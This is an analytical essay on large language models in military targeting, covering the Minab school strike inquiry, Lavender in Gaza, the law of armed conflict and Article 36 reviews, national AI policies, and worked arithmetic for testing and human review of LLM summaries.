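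It is unknown whether Claude played any part in the strike, and CBS News could not verify whether the military used it. Maven also contains image recognition and ordinary database software, so reliance on "the AI in Maven" need not mean reliance on an LLM. Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly marked this school as a military target in Vals AI's test, but that test gave pictures to a later model, so it doesn't establish whether Claude was involved in the strike. For now, unnamed officials with direct knowledge claim there was overreliance on AI at Minab, and the involvement of an LLM is only an inference.

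### The unpublished inquiry and the September hearing

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. Cooper ordered a full inquiry the same month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September the officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for several months.

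Congress has tried to obtain the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed it over (Newsday, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026), and in July lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. Those elections have passed, and there is still no sign of the report. The Democrats won both houses, which gives them the power to open investigations, and The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure* quotes Representative Adam Smith promising "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon and the war.

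The UN mission's published report concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, though prosecutors could use it later. Its finding doesn't depend on whether AI was involved, because failing to check a building is the same failure whatever software the staff used.

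On 16 September, the day before the UN mission announced its findings, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, but none from the Pentagon, Centcom or Palantir. The hearing is therefore good evidence of what informed outsiders fear, but it could not establish what happened inside Centcom.

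### Gaza, Ukraine and China

Lavender, the best-known AI system from the war in Gaza, is not an LLM. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the program had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's six unnamed sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said that a check on a sample had found about 10 per cent of the marks to be wrong, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that it does not use AI to identify militants.

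Lavender scored people by comparing data about them, such as their phone contacts, with data about known militants, so its alleged error rate can't be used to estimate Claude's. The 20 seconds are more relevant, because a rushed officer can approve a name without checking it properly, whatever kind of software produced it. In 2025, +972 and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was training an LLM on intercepted Arabic conversations. It was unclear whether the unit had used the model.

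Most of the AI known to be used on the battlefield in Ukraine recognises objects for drones. Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. An LLM would not fix that, because the problem is detecting the vehicle. Staff on both sides may well use chatbots to translate or summarise, but there is little public evidence of how this has affected operations.

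China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no record of them using LLMs in combat. The Chinese model ChatBIT was only a demonstration. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek's models, which shows that parts of the armed forces want LLMs but not how well they would use them. Almost everything known about LLMs in combat therefore comes from one country's use of them in one war, against an enemy with much weaker air defences.

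### Why strike counts say little about accuracy

The site struck in Minab was presumably among the more than 1,000 targets hit on the first day. Both missiles reached the site their crews had aimed at, so the strike succeeded by the usual measure of a weapon. The error was in the choice of target, and the number of strikes and the hours saved don't show such errors. A headquarters that got 20 of 2,000 targets wrong would report the same total as one that got 200 wrong.

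Other figures from the war are also poor measures of error. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60 per cent of the time. That figure measures object recognition, not an LLM's performance, and people review the results before a strike. Iran's Red Crescent says that the American and Israeli campaign damaged more than 20,000 non-military buildings. Some may have stood next to lawful targets, so the total can't show how often staff chose the wrong target.

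We also can't tell whether AI made targeting worse in this war, because there is no similar campaign without AI to compare it with. The Pentagon shortened the planning and cut the civilian-harm teams as well, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to Minab. People made similar mistakes long before LLMs. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because military databases still had its old address. In August 2021 an American drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul after a misidentification. Supporters of adoption can fairly say that human staffs have never handled outdated data well, but they can't yet show that staffs with LLMs handle it better.

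Better records would answer many of these questions. For each target, investigators would need to know who or what first proposed it, when someone last checked the intelligence behind it, what the LLM received and wrote, and how long each reviewer spent. They would also need the targets that reviewers rejected, and the same information about targets that staff prepared without an LLM. Someone would also have to find out what each missile hit in a random sample of strikes, not only those that reached the news.

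The sample would have to be large. Suppose investigators examined 200 of 2,000 strikes and found that 6 had hit the wrong target. The estimated error rate would be 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent, or 28 to 128 of the 2,000 strikes. That interval is too wide to detect a modest difference between staffs with and without an LLM, but the estimate would still be far more information than anyone outside the Pentagon has now.

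The records may not exist. The US National Archives tells agencies to keep AI outputs that they rely on for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, both political opponents of President Trump, asked the White House how it keeps such records. They cited press reports that Trump had spent hours with the chatbot Grok in December 2025 and had asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. The claim rests on those reports. If it is true, an LLM has advised a head of state on the consequences of using force, and its answers would be as worth keeping as a general's written advice.

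### Whether adoption can still be prevented

It is too late for the United States to keep LLMs out of war altogether. The Pentagon's January strategy aims to give all three million of its staff advanced AI tools "at all classification levels". According to CNN's sources, analysts in at least one special operations command have used a chatbot on wartime intelligence.

The armed forces may still be able to do without LLMs. Montgomery, who thinks highly of these systems, told CBS News that a country could still fight a war without AI, though it would be "less desirable". There is also no public evidence that an LLM has chosen a target and attacked it without a person's approval, so that use can still be prevented. It is harder to judge whether LLMs can be kept from ranking targets. If Claude did this in Iran, supporters of restraint would have to persuade commanders to give up a working tool,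 which is harder than persuading them not to adopt one.

The war may also make governments underestimate the harm caused by errors. Commanders saw within a day that they could hit more than 1,000 targets, but nine months later the public still has no official account of how a school became one of them. Other governments deciding whether to adopt such systems can see the speed of the strikes but have to rely on leaks to learn about the mistakes. Publishing the Minab report would give them a better idea of the risk, even if it showed that no LLM was involved.

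## What law and national policy already require

No treaty mentions language models, but the law of armed conflict applied to every strike in the war with Iran, whatever software the staff had used. The ICRC, the Red Cross committee that promotes this law, holds that it covers all uses of AI in warfare, including decision-support systems. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China and most NATO members are parties to it, but the United States, Iran and Israel are not. The US government still accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

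Civilian AI laws place almost no limits on military use of LLMs. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and China's rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public. The limits on a headquarters' use of an LLM therefore come from the general law of war and its own defence ministry's rules.

### Acting on an LLM's summary

Suppose a commander uses an LLM to summarize 60 intelligence reports, and the summary places an enemy battalion's headquarters in a two-storey building. Under the principle of distinction, the commander may attack the building only if it is a military objective, and the Protocol requires a commander in doubt about a house or a school to presume that it is civilian. The commander therefore needs to know which reports support the claim and how old they are. If 12 reports mention the headquarters but all repeat one sighting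 from four months ago, the commander has only one piece of evidence, and it may be out of date.

States disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that only substantial doubt counts. No state has expressed the threshold as a percentage, so a commander who knows that a model gets 3 per cent of such identifications wrong has no official figure to compare that with.

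To judge whether an attack was proportionate, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. An LLM's summary may correctly identify a building as an enemy headquarters but omit a line in one report about two families living upstairs. A commander who read only the summary would expect no civilian deaths, even though the report was in the commander's own headquarters' files.

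The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, staff can open the original reports, order a new satellite image and ask an analyst who knows the district. If it is a missile launcher about to fire, they may have two minutes, enough to look at live drone video and little else. A two-minute check could therefore be lawful for the launcher but not for the building. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and a recent image or the school's own website could have corrected the old label.

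The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns that someone who attacks solely on the basis of a system's output acts as a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC holds that a person must decide whether the attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available and not only the system's output. If Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes on Iran, as Military Times reported, the officers who approved those strikes still had to decide for themselves whether they were lawful.

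The law probably requires a commander who uses an LLM to have some idea of how often it is wrong about the kind of question being asked, just as a commander who relies on an informant should know the informant's record. The commander doesn't have to understand how the model computes its answers. Armed forces have published no such error rates for LLMs.

### Who answers for a wrong target

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war and owes compensation if they break the law, even if software gave them wrong information. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $28 million to China for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

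Holding a person responsible is much harder. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that the aircrew were not to blame, because others had given them the wrong target. It also advised against charging senior leaders, because officials of another agency had supplied the wrong information. No court can try an LLM, and everyone in a chain that included one could make a similar defence.

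War crimes generally require intent, though some courts accept recklessness. An officer who honestly believed an LLM's wrong summary would probably have committed no crime. A prosecutor could prove recklessness more easily if the officer knew that the model often made such mistakes, so an armed force that never measures the model's error rate may, perversely, be protecting its officers. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But an LLM can't commit a crime, so this doctrine doesn't cover its errors.

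Military discipline can punish mere carelessness, but it is applied unevenly. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and charged none of them with a crime. It disciplined nobody after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. That is broadly right legally. But the operator may have had four minutes for each target and no say in which model was used, and the officials who chose the model and set the pace may have broken no rule that a court could apply to them.

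Suppliers are also well protected from liability. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. It is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot has specifications that precise. The warning condition gives suppliers a reason to tell the government how their models fail.

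### Whether advice software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An LLM that ranks targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is about whether it is a "means or method of warfare".

The Protocol does not define "means" or "method" of warfare. The ICRC argues that AI built into a weapon is a means of warfare and that AI which influences how forces use weapons is part of the method. It wants states to review decision-support systems that affect the use of weapons, enable cyber operations or play a part in detention. In a paper in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), the legal scholar Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan also favours reviewing decision-support systems, but she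 classes them as means.

Sceptics can reply that maps, telephones and binoculars also influence how forces use weapons, yet they don't undergo legal review. On this view, the software harms no one until a commander orders an attack, and the law already governs that order. The United States is not bound by Article 36 and reviews weapons under its own rules.

The comparison with a telephone seems weak to many lawyers because a telephone doesn't propose targets. It works better for an LLM that only translates or formats documents. Hoffberger-Pippan borrows four criteria from the scholar Klaudia Klonowska to help separate such cases: the system's bearing on compliance with IHL, how integral it is to military decisions, how significant it is to operations, and whether it contributes to offensive capability. A recruiter's chatbot meets none of them, while a model that ranks targets in Maven probably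 meets all four. A model that summarises intercepted calls is harder to place, because staff might use the summary to plan an attack or a supply route.

Reviewers would miss such differences if they assessed only the product, so they would have to approve particular uses. Article 36 allows this because it requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances". Lawyers could, for example, approve an LLM for summarising reports on fixed targets if staff open the sources, and refuse it where staff lack the time to do so.

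Whether a system is classed as a weapon already affects how much scrutiny it gets. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth ordered lawyers in September 2026 to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Counter-drone systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review. The memo doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule for them would exempt most decision support from such review.

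### A model that changes after approval

Article 36 reviews normally take place before a weapon enters service. Hoffberger-Pippan sees three difficulties in applying them to LLMs. The models show abilities nobody predicted, so reviewers can't list in advance everything a model might do. The models also change, so they need further reviews after deployment. They work alongside other software, so it is unclear where a review should stop.

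Her description of LLMs as self-learning needs some qualification. A deployed LLM's weights normally change when the developer supplies a new version, not as people use it. Its answers can also change when staff rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to another database. A review would therefore have to record the version, the instructions, the data sources and the approved task, and lapse when any of these changed substantially.

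American policy has a rule of this kind for autonomous weapons. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, officials must approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and the term would be hard to define for an LLM, because a minor update might leave its summaries of supply reports unchanged but make it more willing to guess at the identity of a building.

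Testing also takes time and gives limited assurance. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval). At 1,000 recommendations a day, that would mean up to about 10 wrong ones. The result applies only to the version tested, so staff have to repeat the tests for each new version. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for a legal review that depends on new tests.

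Hoffberger-Pippan proposes adding a duty of due diligence, a continuing obligation to manage a known risk as knowledge about it improves. This is better suited than a single approval to software that keeps changing. She acknowledges that states would still have to decide what the duty involves, so for now her proposal is an argument about where the law may be heading.

### The Red Cross's two positions

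The ICRC accepts that commanders may use decision-support systems and does not ask for a ban. It thinks careful use could reduce civilian harm, for instance by alerting troops to civilians nearby or helping planners choose a less destructive weapon. It insists that the output must support a human decision without replacing it. Its concerns include errors that pass from one system to the next, and training data that stop being representative once the enemy adapts. It starts from existing IHL and says states could add law, guidance or policy where necessary.

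The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose behavior users can't understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest to certain military targets, with limits on time, area and number of attacks. An ICRC working paper (2026) warns that weapons aimed at people endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers, and that police might eventually use them too.

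The committee would ban a weapon whose user couldn't explain how it chose a target, but would allow an equally opaque LLM to recommend the same target, as long as a person made the legal decision. That distinction is reasonable if the person examines the evidence, but if they approve every recommendation, the risk to people on the ground is much the same as with the banned weapon.

### What national policies cover

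| Policy | Does it cover LLM decision support? | Testable requirement or principle? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | Compulsory tests, without a pass mark | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes, mainly to speed adoption | Deadlines for adoption | The Secretary of War |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes | General standards, with test methods to follow | The White House and agency heads |
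| British defence AI policy (2022 and 2024) | Yes | Compulsory risk assessments, without a common pass mark | The Ministry of Defence |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | Principles | Members, and NATO for its own systems |
| China's position paper (2021) | In general terms | Principles | No public mechanism |

Directive 3000.09, often cited as the American rule on military AI, does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". Weapons that find or prioritise targets for an operator count as semi-autonomous, so an LLM built into one would need testing. An LLM in separate planning software falls outside the directive, even if it produces the same list of targets.

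For the weapons its policy covers, the Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy and "sufficient confidence" in the results. The policy puts an under secretary in charge of research towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not set any thresholds itself. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

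The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. It doesn't require a human operator to be "in the loop", though the official who spoke to NOTUS also claimed that one always has been under the directive. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, which a bill before the Senate would supply.

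The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No update seems to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software running a kill chain should itself count as a weapon system, which would bring much decision-support software under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions within the existing structure. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems. The current text covers that risk only if the software is part of a weapon.

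The presidential memorandum is broader than the directive because it covers all AI that defence and intelligence agencies adopt. The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate lawfully. But "reliable" means only that a system performs "as required", and the memorandum leaves others to set the requirements. It ordered standard test methods within 120 days, though some of these may be classified. It also forbids suppliers from making material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The approval process would be a natural point at which to test an updated model.

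The memorandum's passage on accountability is narrow. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", which in context are those on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The general requirement to obey the law protects foreign civilians, but the memorandum does not spell it out. The most concrete sanction is for companies, since agencies must end contracts with those that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers. Nobody harmed by a breach can sue under the memorandum.

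The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from removing human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The final Political Declaration of 2023 had already left out similar wording.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, finds three different formulas for AI targeting among Australia's partners. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A separate 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, applies to AI across the armed forces, including decision support. It requires an assessment of ethical risks and makes named senior officers responsible for compliance. This makes it the most developed of these policies for a staff officer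 using an LLM, though the ministry checks its own compliance. Britain is also bound by Article 36, but doesn't publish its reviews.

NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for the use of AI in defence, covering lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and bias. The reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them, in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's 2020 principles. A general chatbot fits this principle badly because people value it for handling whatever task they give it. NATO can apply the principles to its own version of Maven, but it can't punish a member that ignores them.

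China's 2021 position paper on military AI says that weapon systems should remain under human control and that new weapons and methods should comply with IHL. Article 36 binds China as a party to the Protocol. China has no public rule on what an officer must check before acting on an LLM's advice, though its armed forces may have unpublished rules. Its stated position is therefore evidence of what it is willing to endorse in public, but weak evidence of what it does in practice.

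### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of existing law point out that its duties apply to the attack, whichever tool the staff used. Commanders have always had to act on doubtful intelligence. A detailed rule about today's LLMs could be out of date within a year. An article in the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on how well the technology performs than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement in using it. Software might even improve compliance. Harper, of the Geneva Academy, suggests that a system combining battlefield data with the full body of IHL could make proportionality assessments more precise, though she thinks the benefits depend on whether armed forces define success as lawful conduct or as speed.

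Critics reply that general duties don't specify how much checking is enough when a staff receives hundreds of recommendations. Guyot and Moyes, who work for a campaign group named after Article 36, argue in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026) that states should stop using AI target recommendations until new rules exist, and that those rules should prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made recommendations for informal UN discussions in June, but such discussions can't bind anyone.

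The disagreement is largely about what "feasible" means. If the list of recommended targets grows but the staff does not, reviewers may have only four minutes for each. A lawyer defending the staff could say that no longer review was feasible. A critic could answer that the commander was free to attack fewer targets. The critic's argument is stronger when targets are fixed and pose no immediate threat, because the duty to verify applies to each attack and the Protocol makes no exception for a long list. But the text leaves open whether the pace of a campaign is a circumstance the commander has to accept or a choice the commander must justify, and no international court has settled the question for AI-generated lists.

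Existing law is therefore adequate for condemning a clear failure, such as a strike on a building that nobody checked. It gives much less guidance to an officer who has checked a target for four minutes and must decide whether to spend another minute checking.

### What staff must label and record

The law of war doesn't require an analyst to tell a commander that an LLM wrote a report, and no published Pentagon rule clearly does either. American intelligence standards do require analysts to describe their sources, and that requirement might cover chatbots. The report about the Chinese ship apparently included no such disclosure.

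The Pentagon is stricter about computer code. Under rules in force since 8 September 2026, it treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These rules show that the Pentagon considers labels and version records practical for at least one kind of AI output.

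Requirements to keep records of targeting advice are weaker. The National Archives' instruction to keep AI outputs that inform decisions could cover this advice, but it doesn't require a headquarters to note how long a reviewer spent or which sources the reviewer opened. The Senate bill described by Arms Control Today would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, but because it builds on Directive 3000.09, it may not cover a chatbot that only advises. Without such records, investigators would struggle to establish whether an officer did everything feasible to verify a target, and an officer who had done so would struggle to prove it.

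## How states can prepare, and the evidence for each measure

The law of war requires commanders to verify a target but leaves the method largely to each armed force. In a hypothetical brigade headquarters, six officers review the files on every possible target. Each file contains satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and lawyers' notes, and often runs to 40 pages. The officers want an LLM to reduce each file to one page.

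An officer with many files to read may read only that page before recommending an attack, even though the request sounds modest. The brigade can take precautions before it adopts the tool, while staff use it and after something goes wrong. Hardly any armed force has published a trial of such precautions, so the evidence for most of them comes from exercises, past accidents and arithmetic.

### Functions closed to the tool

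The brigade first decides what the LLM may not do. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*, by an official who has worked in the Pentagon and the White House, argues that the real question is where to automate staff work. Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo, would bar an LLM from independently starting, approving or carrying out the use of force, the nomination or ranking of targets, changes to the rules of engagement, or operational plans in a crisis.

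Because of the word "independently," Solomon's rule would still allow the LLM to rank the brigade's targets, provided a designated official approved the ranking and recorded the approval. The brigade could go further and bar the LLM from ranking targets altogether. One reason to do so, given in a War on the Rocks article on campaign planning, is that more analysis can't settle which risks are acceptable or which objective should come first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to soldiers, even with human oversight.

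No experiment has measured whether a written boundary reduces mistakes, and staff can cross one without noticing. For example, an officer with 12 summaries and one hour might ask the LLM which to read first, without realizing that this asks it to rank them, which the boundary forbids. The brigade can make this harder by letting the software open only one file per request, so that it cannot compare files. That would also prevent some useful work, such as spotting that two files describe the same building.

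### What the contract has to allow

A brigade doesn't normally buy its own LLM, so it depends on the terms its defence ministry negotiated. It needs notice of every new version and the right to keep the old one until the new one passes a test. It also needs access for independent testers, ownership of its own records and money for repairs.

*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes the US Army War College's trial of Donovan, an LLM product from Scale AI, in a week-long classified war game in May 2025. Donovan's movement times were guesses rather than calculations, its reasoning about geography was poor, and it lost track of earlier exchanges. It did not improve because the programme that paid for the licences could not pay the company to fix these problems.

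Kane and Chaudhry (2026) add in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights. They also criticise the presidential memorandum of June 2026 for favouring suppliers that impose few limits on use while the Pentagon can't independently check what any supplier delivers.

The brigade could ask suppliers for a list of the model's known weaknesses, updated with each version. This would be less contentious than a supplier's veto, because it would provide much of the benefit of a warning like Anthropic's without giving a company any say over operations. It would work only if suppliers could report weaknesses without losing the contract.

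### Three hundred files without a mistake

Someone other than the supplier then has to test the LLM. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks. They want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, which would compare each system with human analysts and try to provoke errors. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has made such comparisons with Maven, a system already in service. As of 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for Maven's image recognition.

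For the brigade's test, two analysts read each file and list the facts that a summary must include, such as the date of the last sighting and any sign of civilians. The LLM makes an error if it omits or contradicts one of these facts, or adds a claim that the file doesn't support. The brigade will accept an error rate below 1 per cent.

Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1 per cent. The LLM then has a 0.99 chance of getting any one file right, and a chance of 0.99ⁿ of getting *n* files right in a row. The brigade wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a model this bad would rarely pass:

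0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The brigade needs to check 299 files without finding an error to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If it allows one error, it needs to check 473.

The test is hard to pass, even for a model that meets the standard.

| True error rate | Chance of 299 files without an error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
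| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A supplier whose model fails will want another try, and each new try gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. Testing models from competing companies also raises the chance that a bad one passes. Kane and Chaudhry count eight vendors authorised for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. If all eight offered models with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent, the chance that at least one would pass is about one in three. The brigade should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and use new files each time.

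The result also applies only to files like those in the test. Suppose 269 of the 299 files describe isolated military sites and 30 describe buildings in towns. A perfect score on 30 files is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, so the brigade would have learned very little about the cases where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. To make the 1 per cent claim for buildings in towns, it would need about 300 files of that kind.

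If a file still describes a school as a barracks, even an LLM with a perfect score on the test will repeat the mistake, as an accurate summary of the Minab record would have done. The test measures how accurately the LLM reads a file, so the brigade needs a separate rule about how old a file can be before someone has to order a new image.

### A new version or a new theatre

Even a better model may fail in different places from the one it replaces, so each new release needs its own test. Kane and Chaudhry want testers to repeat their work with every version, but the Pentagon's strategy leaves only 30 days after release to do so.

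The two demands may be easier to reconcile than they sound. If two analysts need an hour each per file, the first test takes about 600 hours of work. Ten analysts working ten-hour days could finish it in six days. Later tests would mostly involve checking summaries, because they could reuse the lists of facts as long as the supplier had never seen the files. So 30 days is enough if there are enough testers. They would have to work at a central laboratory, since the brigade has only six reviewers. But Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

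Kane and Chaudhry want to speed up the approval that software needs before it can run on a Pentagon network. Officials check whether the software endangers the network, and a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. Because the version they reviewed is often obsolete by then, Kane and Chaudhry would grant provisional authorisation and keep monitoring the software. They insist that the test of whether the software does its job must stay separate and must not be relaxed.

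Moving to a new theatre can invalidate the test even if the model stays the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system validated only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics or East Asia, even if its developers trained it on a wide range of landscapes. They are mainly concerned with AI that recognises targets, but the files an LLM reads also change with the theatre. Suppose the brigade deploys to islands where a fifth of its files are intercepts in a language absent from the test. If the LLM errs on 0.5 per cent of the familiar files and 5 per cent of the new ones, its overall error rate becomes 1.4 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5), above the limit. The brigade should stop using the LLM on the new files until it has tested the model on about 300 of them. It may not have 300 in the first weeks of a war, and until it does, it has to read the new files in full.

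### Enough minutes and enough people

Each summary now goes to a reviewer, who is supposed to open the sources. American targeting doctrine requires positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Kane and Chaudhry point out that these steps work only if analysts have time to do them carefully.

The brigade could require two reviewers to spend at least 20 minutes each on every file. Its six officers can each review files for eight hours a day, or 2,880 minutes in total, so they could approve at most 72 files a day (2,880 ÷ 40). If the LLM summarises 300 files in a day, the other 228 have to wait. A file on a missile launcher that is about to fire can't be delayed, so the rule needs an exception, and someone has to count how often commanders use it.

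Nobody has established that 20 minutes is the right figure. The brigade could find its own by giving reviewers summaries with known errors, allowing 5, 10, 20 or 40 minutes to check them, and seeing at what point extra time stops helping them catch more errors. It should repeat the test after some months, because if LLM users check less over time, as Defense One says researchers at Wharton found, the first week's results would overstate how many errors reviewers catch later. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay suggests measuring how sleep loss affects soldiers' mistakes with AI and setting limits accordingly. A minimum review time doesn't guarantee checking, since a reviewer can spend the required 20 minutes looking at a screen without thinking.

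The cap depends on the number of staff, and AI gives defence ministries a reason to employ fewer. A ministry that cuts staff because it expects savings loses some of the people who can check the tool. In the brigade, cutting three of the six reviewers would reduce the cap to 36 files. A commander who still wanted 72 would have to halve the minimum time, and would probably be tempted to. In her Foreign Affairs essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examines AI's wider effect on military decision-making and human judgment.

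Richards and Arrington (2026) argue for smaller headquarters, because a small staff can disperse more easily and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. Their paper, *The Machine Staff*, proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and is accountable for the result. Their main evidence is a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An AI system drew up plans in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of them viable, whereas human planners took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

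Richards and Arrington acknowledge the limits of this result. The vendor had cleaned up the data before the software received the problem, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces. The trial therefore doesn't show that a headquarters needs fewer people to check whether a target is lawful. Richards and Arrington also concede that an understaffed headquarters may not cope if it loses its network or a section chief during a crisis.

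Losing reviewers seems the greater danger for the brigade, because the junior analysts who write summaries later become the reviewers. An officer who has spent two years reading raw files knows what a good file contains and notices when a summary omits it. If the brigade stops training junior analysts because the LLM does their work, nobody will be able to replace the skilled reviewers when they retire. Richards and Arrington propose a pilot headquarters to test different staff designs, which could help settle the matter. The Pentagon could reduce one staff, leave a similar one unchanged, and plant the same errors in the material both receive to compare how many each catches.

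### Mistakes planted in training

Before the officers depend on the LLM, they should practise finding errors that an instructor has planted in summaries of old files. These should include mistakes the LLM made during its acceptance test, since it is likely to repeat them.

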